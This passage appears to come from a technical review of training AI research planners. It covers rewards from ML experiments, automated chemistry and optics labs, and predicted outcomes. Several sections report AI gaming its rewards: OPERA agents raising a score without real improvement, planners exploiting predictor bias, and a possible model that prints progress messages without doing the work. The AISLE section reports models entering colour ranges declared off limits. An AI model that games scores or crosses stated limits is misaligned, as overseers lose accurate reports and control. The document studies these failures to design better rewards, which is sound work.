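On the post-training task, the search with Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 69.4% in an early round, compared with the baseline of 48.0%. The search found that a plain policy gradient that subtracts the group's average reward did better on this task than GRPO's clipped objective, and then tuned the settings. The closest human comparison is a Stanford graduate course whose students had competed on the same task with the same training time, where the best student reached 68.8%. Both figures are the best of many attempts on the same validation problems, so a gap of 0.6 points is close to a tie.

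The pre-training recipe that cut training time from 35.9 minutes to 19.7 came from Claude Opus 4.5. It still took more than nine times as long as the best human entry in the public contest, which stood at 2.1 minutes as of December 2025. The recipe combined changes to the model's architecture and settings with checkpoint averaging. Checkpoint averaging was useful, but it was also one of two ideas that the trained planner came to propose at the expense of others.

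The search needed far fewer experiments than reinforcement learning. Ten rounds of search came to 500 or 800 ideas, whereas reinforcement learning used roughly 10,000 on the post-training task and 8,700 on the pre-training task. But the comparison is not fair, because the search used Claude and GPT-5 models while reinforcement learning used the much weaker Qwen3-30B. In the search, Opus kept improving with more rounds, while Sonnet and GPT-5 levelled off early.

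### When experiments take different amounts of time

Si and colleagues gave all runs on a task the same time limit. Agents for machine-learning engineering usually have more freedom. They write a whole program to solve a prediction problem, and that program may fit a simple formula in under a second or train a neural network for hours. Researchers often test these agents on MLE-bench, a set of 75 past competitions from the website Kaggle, where an agent earns a bronze, silver or gold medal by matching the scores of the best human entrants. Many use a smaller version with 22 competitions.

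If the trainer waits for every program to finish, most of the machines stand idle. In asynchronous training, the trainer instead updates the planner with whatever results have come in, while slower programs continue to run. *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (Yang, He-Yueya and Liang, 2025) found that asynchronous training pushes a planner towards quick experiments. On one text-classification task, run times fell sharply during training until the planner settled on logistic regression, a simple statistical model that took less than a second and scored worse than slower alternatives.

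Their explanation starts from the number of results that the trainer receives in a period of length *T*:

results for a program ≈ (probability of the program × T) / run time

With equal probabilities, a one-minute program sends back ten results for every one from a ten-minute program, and so has ten times as much influence on the planner. Yang and colleagues correct for this by giving each result a weight equal to its run time, divided by the average run time in the batch:

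parameter change ∝ average of (run time × advantage × gradient of the program's log-probability)

The run times then cancel out.

The formula holds if each program gets a share of machine time equal to its probability. Commonly, however, each machine gets a new program from the planner as soon as it finishes the last one. The counts then even out if the planner stays the same for long enough, so the bias comes from the early results. Suppose that 100 machines start together and that each program is equally likely to take one minute or ten. During the first nine minutes, the trainer receives about 100 fast results and no slow ones. By the time a slow result arrives, the planner may already be proposing fewer slow programs. Time limits add to the bias because a program that runs out of time never gets a score. In this arrangement, weighting by run time is a rough remedy, and it could give slow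 programs too much influence later.

In practice, the weighting helped the planner find solutions based on gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees. These solutions took longer to run but scored higher. Average run times still fell gradually.

After training, the 3-billion-parameter planner beat the much larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet by an average of 22% over 12 competitions. The comparison favours the small model because Yang and colleagues chose competitions on which it could already produce a valid solution and trained it separately for each one. They also used the benchmark's own grader both as the reward and to select the best of 128 attempts, which they reported. Agents that follow the benchmark's usual rules have to judge their progress without seeing the hidden test labels.

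Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, made all the experiments short instead. They used language models to turn 60 competitions into 848 artificial training tasks with 50–200 data points each, which cut the average run time from 196 seconds to 14. Planners trained on these tasks did better on real competitions. With the framework used in training, the largest planner won medals in 6 of 22 competitions, up from 3 before training. With another framework, AIDE, it won 3 both before and after training, so the improvement depended partly on the surrounding software.

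A planner can also learn to treat time as a cost. Tian and Yang (2026), in *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, reward each program with:

score − ρ × run time

Here ρ estimates the score per second of the best programs so far. If ρ is 0.01, a program that scores 0.80 in 20 seconds gets a reward of 0.60, and one that scores 0.90 in 60 seconds gets 0.30. A script that crashes on its first line uses almost no time, so without a special rule it would get a higher reward than many genuine attempts. Tian and Yang therefore give every failed program a score of −10 and count it as having used the full time limit.

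Over the 22 competitions, this planner's average score within a fixed time was 19.2% better than that of a planner trained on scores alone, leaving out the competitions with the largest and smallest improvements. In one example, its program took 5 seconds and had a prediction error of 0.469, while the other planner's took 13 seconds and had an error of 0.727.

Sherry Yang worked on both methods, which have different aims. Weighting by run time keeps speed from influencing the planner by accident, whereas penalizing run time makes speed part of the goal. The penalty makes sense for an engineer with a fixed budget, but it could steer a scientific planner away from a slow method that gives the best result.

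### Partial credit for failed runs

At the start of training, most of a small model's programs fail. Yang and colleagues point out that giving every failure the same score doesn't distinguish a program that crashes while loading the data from one that trains a good model but saves its answers in the wrong place.

To tell such programs apart, a second language model inserts print statements into each program before it runs, with messages such as "loaded data". A program that fails completely gets −10. Each message that appears in the output adds 0.1, for steps such as importing libraries, loading the data, and building and training the model. A valid submission gets its actual score, generally between −1 and 1. Even a program that fails near the end scores close to −10, so partial credit matters mainly when there are few valid programs to compare it with. The second model stays frozen because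 a planner that inserted the messages itself could learn to print them without doing the work.

Average scores rose faster with partial credit on the three tasks for which Yang and colleagues plot the comparison. Training runs that gave no partial credit more often ended without any valid solution.

Zhou and colleagues tested partial credit more directly. Their reward gave 0.1 for correct formatting, 0.3 for a valid submission, 0.1 for beating the median human, and a further 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1 for reaching the bronze, silver and gold levels, for a maximum of 1. They compared it with a sparse reward that gave 0.1 for formatting and 0.9 for gold.

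| Size of the planner | Medals, untrained | Medals, sparse reward | Medals, partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 3 of 22 | 3 of 22 | 5 of 22 |
| 14 billion parameters | 4 of 22 | 4 of 22 | 5 of 22 |
| 30 billion parameters | 3 of 22 | 3 of 22 | 6 of 22 |

Training with the sparse reward did not change the number of medals any planner won. The differences are only one to three competitions, but they are in the same direction at all three sizes. The sparse reward was an extreme case, though, because a planner that rarely reaches gold gets almost no information from it.

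A failed run can also become training material. *AceGRPO* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds the broken program and its error message to a pool of tasks, and the planner may later have to repair it. Working programs enter the pool as tasks to improve. The trainer then favours tasks on which recent attempts got varied scores and still had room to improve. Yang and colleagues had tried giving failed programs back to their planner and saw little benefit, perhaps because their planner was a tenth the size of the 30-billion-parameter model in *AceGRPO*.

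The reward in *AceGRPO* combines the share of human competitors that a program beats with its improvement over the previous version, measured as a fraction of the remaining gap to 100%. Going from 80% to 90% closes half the gap, as does going from 20% to 60%, so small late improvements still earn a substantial reward. The trained planner produced a valid submission in all 22 test competitions.

Partial credit has a drawback if the planner can collect most of it with mediocre work. Under the reward that Zhou and colleagues use, a properly formatted program that runs but beats few humans already gets 0.4. Du, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *MLExpert*, grade failures too, but they set the levels so that mediocre work counts against the planner:

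| Result of the experiment | Reward |
|---|---|
| Error caused by the planner | −1.0 |
| No error, but nothing to score | −0.6 |
| Valid submission without a medal | −0.4 |
| Bronze or silver | 1.0 |
| Gold | 2.0 |

A valid submission also gains 0.2 if it improves on the previous one and loses 0.2 if it does worse. Du and colleagues use these numbers directly as advantages, without subtracting a group average. A program that works but wins no medal therefore becomes less probable, whereas under GRPO it would become more probable whenever the rest of its group did worse. This method probably requires a planner that already wins medals fairly often, since otherwise almost every update would only make the planner's attempts less probable.

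The planner writes and runs many programs in a single project. Each experiment's reward applies to all the decisions made since the previous result, and training proceeds without waiting for the project to end. The trainer spent 39.3% of its time waiting for data, compared with 87.6% when GRPO was run on whole projects.

Averaged over three evaluations, the planner won medals in 37.9% of the 22 competitions before any training and in 62.1% after imitating stronger models. Reinforcement learning with the new method raised this to 72.7%, while GRPO on whole projects resulted in 56.1%. The new method's improvement over imitation is well outside the variation between evaluations, but GRPO's apparent decline is not. Removing the adjustment of 0.2 for progress lowered the result to 66.7%, so the levels in the table do not explain all of the gain.

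## Rewards from physical laboratories

A chemist who tests a plan at the bench has to pay for the materials, wait for the reaction to finish and trust the equipment. The result is also harder to interpret than the score of a training run, because a yield of 5% may come from a bad plan, an old reagent or a blocked pump.

### How many experiments a laboratory can supply

Lee and colleagues trained their small network on 2,000 rewards, and Si and colleagues used roughly 10,000 for their post-training task. Lin and colleagues estimated that a modest training run for a large planner would need 25,600 rewards.

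Two examples show roughly how quickly automated laboratories can supply experimental results. *AlphaFlow* (Volk, Epps and colleagues, 2023) describes a self-driving laboratory that grows nanocrystals in a single droplet of liquid. Seven steps take 57 minutes, so a full experiment of 20 steps takes about 2.7 hours. AISLE, short for AI Scientists' Last Exam, is a benchmark in which AI models run simpler experiments on real equipment. Its first round took 46,626 minutes for 4,079 runs, or about 11 minutes each, according to 机器之心's *AI Scientists「终极大考」，全球首个真实湿实验的Physical AI Verifier来了* (2026), a report by a Chinese technology outlet.

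The table shows how long one machine would need at each speed, and how long a chemist would need at five reactions a day, every day of the year.

| Rewards needed | 11 minutes each | 2.7 hours each | Five a day by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 16 days | 7 months | 13 months |
| 10,000 | 11 weeks | 3 years | 5.5 years |
| 25,600 | 7 months | 8 years | 14 years |

The two machine columns assume that the robot works day and night without a fault. Sisson (2026), in *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*, reports on laboratories that do run around the clock, but the title suggests that they still need a good deal of help from graduate students.

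Adding robots shortens training only up to a point, because each update of the planner depends on earlier results. Si and colleagues trained a planner on the pre-training task for 68 rounds, with 128 ideas in each round. If each experiment took a day, those rounds would take 68 days even with a separate robot for every idea in a round, and the extra robots would not reduce the cost of materials.

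A laboratory can also get more data from each run by measuring it repeatedly. AlphaFlow moves its droplet back and forth past an optical sensor and records a spectrum on every pass, so about 700 reagent injections yielded more than 9,000 data points. Those points are much less informative than 9,000 separate experiments, since many were taken from the same droplet less than a minute apart.

### Noise, drift and broken equipment

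Suppose two plans have true yields of 60% and 63%, and repeated runs of each plan vary with a standard deviation of 5 points. If a chemist runs each plan once, the worse plan will give the higher yield about 34% of the time. Reducing that to 5% would take about 15 runs of each plan. Reinforcement learning can work with fewer repeats because random errors partly cancel across many different plans, but the noise still makes each update less reliable, so training needs more updates.

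Automation can keep random error small. When Volk and colleagues repeated a seven-step procedure five times, the wavelength of interest had a standard deviation of only 0.4 nanometres.

Drift was a bigger problem for them because their sodium sulfide solution changed as it aged, so the same injection gave different results on different days. To keep the variation manageable, they used the solution only when it was between 5 and 60 hours old.

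Group-based training offers some protection against changes in laboratory conditions. If an ageing reagent lowers all eight yields in a group by 10 points, subtracting the group's average removes the error. This works only if the eight plans run under the same conditions. If a robot runs them one after another over several days, the later plans will look worse than they are, so the laboratory should at least shuffle the order.

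A broken machine does more damage to training. If seven plans each yield 60% and a blocked pump reduces the eighth plan's yield to zero, GRPO assigns the eighth plan an advantage of −2.65 and each of the others +0.38. The pump failure has a larger effect on the planner than any real difference among the plans. Discarding every failed run would avoid this, but it would also remove the runs that failed because the plan was bad, which the planner needs in order to learn what to avoid.

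AlphaFlow's software could not fully distinguish failed chemistry from equipment faults. It labelled a droplet as a failure if, for example, the crystals had vanished from the measured liquid, whatever the cause. Volk and colleagues write that the best remedy is to prevent equipment faults, which affected fewer than 1% of their injections. Even a rate that low matters in long procedures, because if 1% of injections had a fault, about 18% of 20-step experiments would have at least one.

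### A self-driving laboratory that chose its own steps

AlphaFlow is an early case of reinforcement learning directly from physical experiments. Its planner had no language model and was far smaller than one.

Volk and colleagues wanted to grow a shell of cadmium sulfide around cadmium selenide crystals a few nanometres across. As the shell grows, the crystals absorb light at a longer wavelength. Chemists normally build the shell in cycles of seven injections: oleylamine, sodium sulfide, two washes with formamide, cadmium acetate, and two more washes. Oleylamine helps the reagents reach the crystals and keeps the crystals suspended.

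The setup was:

- **State:** the previous three injections. The software did not look further back.
- **Actions:** inject oleylamine, sodium sulfide, cadmium acetate or formamide. Volumes and reaction times were fixed.
- **Reward:** how steeply a combined quality score rose, over the last eight measurements, as the absorption wavelength changed.

The quality score combined the wavelength, the brightness of the light the crystals emit and a measure of how uniform their sizes are. Volk and colleagues rewarded the slope rather than this score. Adding cadmium and sulfide without a wash in between makes the wavelength jump, which can raise the score while badly damaging the crystals. Rewarding the slope favours steady growth that preserves quality.

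The slope could also be inflated, because the first injection of oleylamine lowers both the quality score and the wavelength, and a lower starting point can make the later rise look steeper. The final version therefore counted only improvements in quality and treated every change in wavelength as positive. Volk and colleagues could make these corrections because they knew what damaged crystals look like in a spectrum. They might not have noticed the problem in a less familiar reaction.

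The planner searched over predicted outcomes instead of using the policy gradient. A set of small neural networks predicted the reward for an injection, and another model predicted whether the droplet would survive it. Before each step, the software evaluated all 256 possible sequences of four injections and chose a first step that was predicted to lead to a high reward or whose outcome was uncertain. It then made the injection, measured the result and retrained both models. The software had to look several steps ahead because an injection of oleylamine brings little immediate reward but determines whether later steps succeed.

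The laboratory first tried every combination of three injections, and 45% of them ruined the droplet. It ran 140 droplets and 920 injections in all, roughly five days of work at about eight minutes per injection. The software then did one run without exploring, always choosing the step with the best predicted result. In that run it repeated a cycle of five injections: oleylamine, sodium sulfide, one wash, cadmium acetate, and oleylamine again.

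This cycle uses two fewer injections than the conventional one. Over six cycles, it shifted the absorption wavelength 26 nanometres further and produced crystals whose light emission was 450% higher. Growth under the conventional method stopped after three cycles.

Much of the difference in growth seems to have come from old starting material, since Volk and colleagues had used a diluted crystal solution over several weeks. With a solution less than two days old, neither method stalled within six cycles, although the new one still gave brighter crystals. Tolerating aged material is useful in a laboratory, but it is a narrower advantage than the main comparison suggests.

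The sequence was still new. Chemists had kept the amount of oleylamine low because they expected an excess to produce stray particles of cadmium sulfide, but AlphaFlow added a second dose of it in place of two washes. Human knowledge had nonetheless narrowed the search considerably. Volk and colleagues supplied only the reagents of the conventional method, in concentrations suited to it, and the first three steps are the same in AlphaFlow's cycle and the conventional one. The software also tried two washes after the sulfide only once, and that droplet failed, which may have led it to abandon that part of the conventional method.

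In a second set of experiments, AlphaFlow kept its new sequence and adjusted the volume and reaction time of each of 20 injections, 40 settings in all. For the first of three starting sizes, the crystals' wavelength shifted as far as before, and their uniformity score was 40% higher by the fourth cycle.

Volk and colleagues also compared this planner with Bayesian optimization in a simulation. The Bayesian method chose all 40 settings at once and found no workable set in 100 simulated experiments, while AlphaFlow's method found one after four. The comparison probably favors AlphaFlow, because Volk and colleagues built the simulation from data AlphaFlow had collected, but the advantage of choosing one step at a time is plausible. If a droplet fails at step three, a step-by-step planner learns which injection to avoid, whereas the Bayesian method learned only that one combination of 40 settings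 had failed.

### Ranked pairs from measured yields

AlphaFlow learned one procedure from scratch. Chemma, the language model for organic chemistry, started with a large body of published reactions and needed only a few new experiments for each problem.

Zhang and colleagues built it on LLaMA-2-7b, an open-weight language model from Meta, and trained it in three stages. In the first, the model learned to imitate the questions and answers about reactions. For the second, they made ranked pairs from the results of published high-throughput experiments, in which robots test one kind of reaction under many conditions. If the ligand XPhos worked better than tBuXPhos in a reaction, the pair was "XPhos > tBuXPhos". They ranked by yield and by selectivity, meaning how strongly the reaction favours the desired product over closely related ones. When one ligand gives more product and another gives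 a purer one, whoever builds the pairs has to decide which matters more.

Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model, Chemma-RM, on these pairs using the Bradley–Terry model. The third stage was proximal policy optimization (PPO). PPO usually updates the planner while the reward model stays fixed, but their supplement describes PPO as training Chemma-RM itself, which makes the procedure less clear. Their search for conditions for the new coupling reaction does not separate the effect of PPO from that of the ranked pairs.

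The wet-lab results entered training by the same route. The chemists turned the nine low yields from their first round into ranked pairs, so between rounds the laboratory supplied a small batch of comparisons rather than a score for each plan during a PPO run. Chemma is therefore weak evidence for reinforcement learning with live physical rewards, even though its developers used both reinforcement learning and a laboratory.

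Ranking makes a small dataset look larger than it is. Nine ligands give up to 36 pairs from only nine measurements, and one faulty yield affects eight of those pairs. All nine ligands also performed poorly, so the pairs could only teach Chemma which ones were slightly better.

Chemma was better at picking known ligands than at inventing them. Zhang and colleagues synthesized three previously unreported ligands that it had proposed. Two gave yields of 6% and 16%, and the third was barely reactive.

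### Agents that read results without training

Some of Chemma's improvement came from adding results to the prompt, without changing the model's parameters. In a test on published reaction data, Chemma first suggested the ligand XPhos, which had a yield of 76.6%. Zhang and colleagues added that result to the prompt and asked for something better. Chemma then suggested a ligand that had a yield of 91.2% with the same base and solvent.

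*LabEvolver* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) relies entirely on this kind of learning. It connects a language model to a robot arm, a balance and a pH meter, and has it mix solutions to a target pH. After each trial, the software records short lessons and the conditions under which they applied, which might include that a solution with a pH of 7.74 needs about 8 grams of acid before the next measurement. It retrieves the relevant lessons at the start of a new trial, promotes the useful ones and eventually deletes those that do not help.

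The time to reach the target pH fell by 48.2%, and the number of actions that a safety check blocked fell by 60.0%. Wang and colleagues did not change the language model, so LabEvolver shows that an agent can benefit from laboratory experience, but not that laboratory rewards can train a planner.

For most laboratories, a memory of this kind is probably more practical. One trial can produce a usable lesson, whereas training on one reward barely changes a large model. A laboratory can also keep the lessons when it switches to a newer model. In a text-based game of household tasks, Wang and colleagues found that the memory helped all four language models they tried. But the agent has to be able to put the lesson into words and retrieve it when it is relevant. Training might pick up regularities too subtle or too numerous for that, if a laboratory could afford enough experiments.

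### When the instrument returns only a score

AlphaFlow and Chemma each reduced a physical result to a slope or a ranking. *OPERA* (Xu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) measured how often such a reduction misleads an agent. Its agents were language models that adjusted optical experiments, and as in LabEvolver, the models' parameters stayed fixed.

There were three tasks. In the first, the agent shaped a laser beam into a target pattern. In the second, it projected patterns of light onto an object to work out its three-dimensional form, and in the third it reconstructed an optical phase from interference fringes. The agents worked in digital twins, which are simulations of particular instruments. After each action, the software computed:

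- a score, which the agent always saw;
- a set of diagnostics, which reported specific faults such as light outside the target area or unusable depth measurements;
- the true physical performance, which the agent never saw.

In half of the comparisons, the agent saw only the score, and in the other half it also saw the diagnostics. Xu and colleagues also varied the instruction. A neutral version asked for the next valid action, while the other told the agent to prioritize raising the score immediately. The table gives the share of decisions after which the score rose but the physical result did not improve.

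| Feedback | Neutral instruction | Told to raise the score |
|---|---|---|
| Score only | 23.6% | 39.0% |
| Score and diagnostics | 0.9% | 1.9% |

In beam shaping, the score could rise while light spilled outside the target area, because the score did not fully count that light. In the three-dimensional task, an agent could cover more of the object without obtaining more valid depth measurements. Such mismatches between score and result were rarer in interferometry, where a better fit to the fringes usually meant a better reconstruction.

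Diagnostics also helped the agents reach the actual goal. They reached the target performance and stayed there in 75.8% of 270 test problems, compared with 33.9–60.1% for four simpler strategies, one of which followed the score alone. The language model seems to have contributed only a little to this result. A fixed rule that used the same diagnostics needed nearly the same share of the experimental budget. The rule did slightly better under familiar conditions, and the language model slightly better when conditions changed. Constrained Bayesian optimization and specialized optical methods also ended with slightly higher physical performance.

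The reward in reinforcement learning must be a single number, so a trainer cannot use the full list of diagnostics as the reward. In a further test, Xu and colleagues combined all the faults into one number and showed it to the agent next to the score. This reduced misleading increases from 39.5% of decisions to 11.6%, while showing each fault separately reduced them to 2.3%. These results suggest that a trainer could subtract a penalty for measured faults from the reward and still include the individual diagnostics in the planner's prompt, although the experiment did not test that combination in training. Diagnostics also cover only the faults that someone has thought to measure.

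Xu and colleagues then ran some of the chosen procedures on real instruments, without showing the agents the new results. For the three-dimensional task, the main setup needed 60.0% of the allowed projections on average, compared with 95.8% for a standard fixed sequence. The laser spots were 0.67 units wide, while the simulation had predicted 0.59 and the target was 0.50.

### Laboratories built to supply rewards

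Periodic Labs, a company in Menlo Park, California, wants to end the shortage of physical results by building its own automated laboratories. Liam Fedus, who led post-training at OpenAI, founded it with Ekin Dogus Cubuk, who led chemistry and materials research at Google DeepMind. 机器之心's *ChatGPT共同创造者Liam Fedus：数学之后，AI该去实验室了* (2026) reports that the company raised $300 million in its first funding round in 2025.

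Periodic Labs plans to use "feedback from physical reality as the reinforcement learning signal", according to *Training an AI Scientist with Feedback from Reality*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview with the founders. A main goal is a superconductor that works at higher temperatures. *Investing in Periodic Labs*, by the investor a16z, describes robots that mix powders and heat them to make new materials.

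Fedus gives several reasons for not relying on published data: two groups may run the same experiment and reach different conclusions, papers leave out important details, and almost nobody publishes failures. The company's launch statement, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AI Scientists in the Lab* (2025), also lists negative results as a benefit of running its own laboratories. Negative results matter for reinforcement learning because a planner that sees only successes cannot learn what to avoid. Fedus chose to work on materials partly because the experiments are relatively quick and the measurements are not too noisy.

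Laboratories can misread experimental results, so the investor goes too far in claiming that you "know definitively whether you were right" once you have predicted a material's properties and made it. A heated powder may contain several compounds, and the laboratory has to identify them before it can score the plan. Laboratories often do this with X-ray diffraction, which produces a pattern of peaks that depends on the arrangement of the atoms. If the laboratory misreads the pattern, the planner gets the wrong reward.

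The company's first model, Periodic Neon, released in September 2026, addresses this problem. It has about a trillion parameters, and the company trained it on its own laboratory data to interpret diffraction patterns. It outperformed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the company's own benchmark. Fedus says that soon after the first small laboratory opened, the scientists had more data than they could interpret. The supply of rewards may therefore depend as much on interpretation as on robots. But Neon interprets results and does not choose experiments, so its performance is not evidence that physical rewards make better planners, which is the central claim of the company's plan.

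AISLE, the benchmark with the 11-minute runs, is a more public attempt to get rewards from laboratories. A Chinese company, 律动造物, started it with universities in Australia, Singapore, Switzerland and the United States. Its software gives models the same tasks and commands at different laboratories, and the first round used two automated sites. The tasks included matching a colour, adjusting an acidity-sensitive formulation, and choosing measurements to estimate how readily a compound gives up a proton.

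Among the models that completed every part, GPT-5.5, by then no longer OpenAI's newest model, scored highest, with 41.19 out of 100. No model led in all four areas of the test, which were efficient exploration, safety, coping with changes in the equipment, and interpreting spectra and images.

Two of the failures matter for using these experiments as rewards. In the colour-matching task, the organizers told the models in advance that certain ranges of colour values were off limits, but almost every model entered them on the way to the target. A reward based only on the final match would reinforce that behaviour. In another test, a pipette gradually began to deliver the wrong volume. The models adjusted their later instructions to compensate but rarely recognized that the pipette needed recalibrating. A planner could therefore get a high reward for a recipe that works only on the faulty pipette.

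The first round tested existing models and did not train any. The organizers intend to use the experiments for training later and have paired each site with a digital twin to save time and materials. A model can try many plans in the twin, send the best ones to the real equipment, and use the measured results to correct the twin. The twin has to be accurate where the planner concentrates its search, which is difficult to guarantee. When Volk and colleagues searched their own simulation for the best settings and ran them in AlphaFlow, the predicted wavelength was 15 nanometres too high.

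## Rewards from predicted experimental results

A digital twin predicts how one instrument will behave. Researchers can use a language model to predict the outcomes of open-ended plans, such as changes to how another language model is trained. A prediction costs a few cents, while the training run it replaces can cost hundreds of dollars.

Lin and colleagues estimate that without predicted results, testing 25,600 plans (100 updates, each with 32 starting points and eight plans per starting point) would take more than a million processor-hours. With their method, LM2LM, they trained a planner on roughly 24,600 plans and ran only 200 real experiments.

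### How LM2LM scores a plan

LM2LM uses three language models but trains only the planner, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, which proposes a change to a training recipe. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol predicts what the change would do. When a plan has to be tested in a real experiment, GPT-6 Astra writes the code.

The predictor's prompt describes the task, the standard recipe and its measured result, the proposed change, and a list of past experiments with their outcomes. The predictor outputs its median estimate of how much the change would lower the trained model's prediction error. The list began with 100 real experiments. Lin and colleagues never retrained the predictor, since adding experiments to the list is enough to change its later estimates.

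The software turns the estimate into a reward in several steps:

1. It divides the predicted gain by a scale for that task, based on the random variation between runs of the standard recipe and the spread of earlier predictions. It then limits the result to between −6 and 6. If the scale is 2, a predicted gain of 5 becomes 2.5, and a predicted gain of 40 becomes 6 instead of 20, so one extreme prediction cannot dominate an update.
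2. A plan that the coding model could not implement gets −6. A plan that repeats the standard recipe or an earlier experiment gets 1 less than the worst valid plan in its group, however good its predicted gain.
3. A valid plan gets a bonus if few others in its group try the same kind of change. If seven plans adjust the learning rate and one changes the attention mechanism, the odd one out gains roughly three quarters of the group's standard deviation, and each of the others loses about a tenth.

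Si and colleagues tried a penalty for shared words, which a planner could avoid by rewording the same idea. The bonus counts kinds of change, so a planner cannot earn it by rewording.

The planner also receives a short history of experiments on its task before it proposes a plan. Few real experiments are available, so the software fills in many of these histories with the planner's own earlier plans and their predicted results.

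### The error that training cannot see

Lin and colleagues write the quantity they want to raise as a sum of two terms:

average real reward = average predicted reward + average of (real reward − predicted reward)

Both averages are over the plans that the current planner writes. The second term is the prediction bias. Training raises the first term because predicted rewards are the only feedback. This feedback doesn't measure the second term, which falls whenever the planner moves towards plans that the predictor overrates.

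This can happen even if the predictor is right on average. Suppose a planner proposes two kinds of change equally often, and neither has any real effect. The predictor gives one kind +1 and the other −1, so the average predicted reward is correctly 0, and a test on these proposals would find no bias. Training then teaches the planner to propose only the first kind. The average predicted reward rises to 1 while the real reward stays at 0, so the predictor now overestimates the reward by 1 on average. The predictor's accuracy on each kind of change is the same as before, but the planner no longer makes the proposals whose errors balanced the others.

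To measure this effect, Lin and colleagues trained one planner for 128 steps with a predictor that kept its original 100 records. At several points they ran the planner's current plans and compared the real results with the predictions. The predictor ranked 72% of pairs of plans correctly at step 16 but only 37% at step 128, below the 50% expected by chance. Over the same period, among the plans that training was making more probable, the share with real results below their group's average rose from 18% to 55%.

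### Running the highest-rated plans

To remedy this, LM2LM pauses training after steps 16, 40 and 64, runs some of the plans with the highest predicted rewards, and adds the measured results to the predictor's list. The three rounds added 31, 38 and 31 experiments. With a fourth round for the longer test, the predictor's accuracy stayed between 61% and 69%.

The improvement came from the new records themselves. When the predictor scored the calibrated planner's step-96 plans, it ordered 61% of pairs correctly with the updated list and 46% with only the original 100 records.

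Calibration corrected the predictor's error on one change to the training recipe for NanoChat, a family of small language models. The change alters how many tokens the optimizer processes before each update. The original list had no experiment on this change, and the predictor gave it a reward between +0.7 and +1.25, although its real reward was about −1.46. With the fixed list, the share of NanoChat plans that included the change rose from 30% to 79% by step 64. With calibration, the first round happened to run seven such plans, five of which made the model worse, and the predicted reward fell to −1.66. The share still rose to 45% before falling to 8% by step 64.

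Calibration works much less well if the software picks the plans at random. The first random round included no plan with the harmful change, so the predictor kept rewarding it until the second round, after step 40. The planner was again slow to respond, and the change peaked at step 48, when it appeared in 80% of NanoChat plans. Random selection also added a misleading record, in which a change to the attention mechanism happened to improve the model it was tested on. The predictor then began to reward that change for the whole OLMo family. The change later appeared in 53% of the planner's plans for new OLMo tasks, where it did harm on average. Across all the test tasks for ordinary language models, the average gain was 17.06 with top-rated selection and 10.84 with random selection.

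Running the top-rated plans exposes overestimates but seldom underestimates, because good plans with low predictions are rarely run. Training also makes the planner less likely to propose them. The bonus for rare directions only partly offsets this.

### Gains in real training runs

Lin and colleagues tested the planners by running four plans from each of 60 starting points on new tasks. LM2LM achieved an average gain of 17.06 thousandths of a bit per byte, while GPT-6 Sol with 300 real experiments in its prompt achieved 6.15. GPT-6 Sol was also the predictor, so the trained planner proposed better changes than the model that had scored it. LM2LM cost $56,100 in experiments, predictions and training, slightly less than the $60,000 that the 300 experiments cost.

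The averages make the advantage look more general than it was. LM2LM did better than GPT-6 Sol with records from only 51.7% of the starting points, and the results varied greatly between families of models:

| Model family | Starting points | GPT-6 Sol with 300 records | LM2LM |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 | 29 | −1.16 | 7.39 |
| Qwen3 | 12 | 29.76 | 67.58 |
| NanoChat | 17 | 0.74 | −1.89 |
| Marin | 2 | 16.56 | 15.15 |

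The 12 Qwen3 starting points account for nearly four fifths of LM2LM's average gain. LM2LM lost from all 17 NanoChat starting points, although no method improved those models by much more than the random variation between runs. Its lead was broader on diffusion language models, which fill in masked text instead of writing from left to right. There it won from 72% of the starting points against GPT-6 Sol with records.

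This planner's best plans also improved with training, unlike those of the planner that Si and colleagues trained on real results. The best of four plans gained 11.4 before training and 23.4 afterwards. The gap between the best and the average shrank from 19.3 to 6.3, which is consistent with the planner writing fewer very bad plans. After training, 39% of its plans still made the model worse.

In a separate test, Lin and colleagues removed every Qwen3 experiment from training and from the predictor's list. The new planner gained 53.72 on Qwen3, while GPT-6 Sol gained 21.63 when given records from the other model families. Putting those records in the untrained planner's prompt did not help it. Training therefore seems to have taught the planner something that transfers between families. But the test had only 12 starting points, and the Qwen3 tasks used the same training data and evaluation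 as the OLMo-3 tasks, so the family was not entirely new.

The study covers one field, and its planner proposes a single change rather than running a whole project. The planner can combine many settings and suggest some new variants, but Lin and colleagues fixed the list of things it may change, as well as the data, the model size and the length of training. The models in the tests had fewer than 500 million parameters, and a change that helps at that size may not help a much larger model.

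### How well language models predict results

LM2LM needs a predictor that can rank plans, and the list of past experiments seems to affect the ranking more than the choice of model does. LM2LM builds on the research world models of Wang and colleagues, who measured rank correlation, where a perfect ranking scores 1 and random guessing averages 0. Across five kinds of machine-learning research, Claude Opus 5 averaged 0.51 without past experiments and 0.77 with experiments from the same setting. Experiments from other settings helped less, raising the average from 0.63 to 0.73 in a different set of tests.

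Wang and colleagues compared 13 language models on one of the settings. The weakest model with records scored 0.64, slightly above the strongest model without them. Without records, raising Opus 5's reasoning effort from lowest to maximum increased its score only from 0.61 to 0.65, while adding records at the lowest effort increased it to 0.89.

Records of past experiments can also mislead a predictor that ignores context. Muon, an optimizer that had usually helped elsewhere, was already part of NanoChat's standard recipe. A simple statistical method that copied the results of similar experiments predicted that another version of Muon would lower the error by 0.018 bits per byte, but it raised the error by 0.036. Opus 5 predicted a rise of 0.035 without seeing any records, perhaps because it accounted for what was already in the recipe.

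*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models predict the results of 1,173 machine-learning experiments proposed by AI models and human experts. It measured each prediction's error relative to the usual change in score from one experiment to the next. Predicting no change from the previous score gave an error of 0.61, and random variation would leave even a perfect predictor with an error of at least 0.21. The best models had closed about half of that gap. The error has fallen by about 0.05 a year, so on the current trend models would not close 90% of the gap until 2030.

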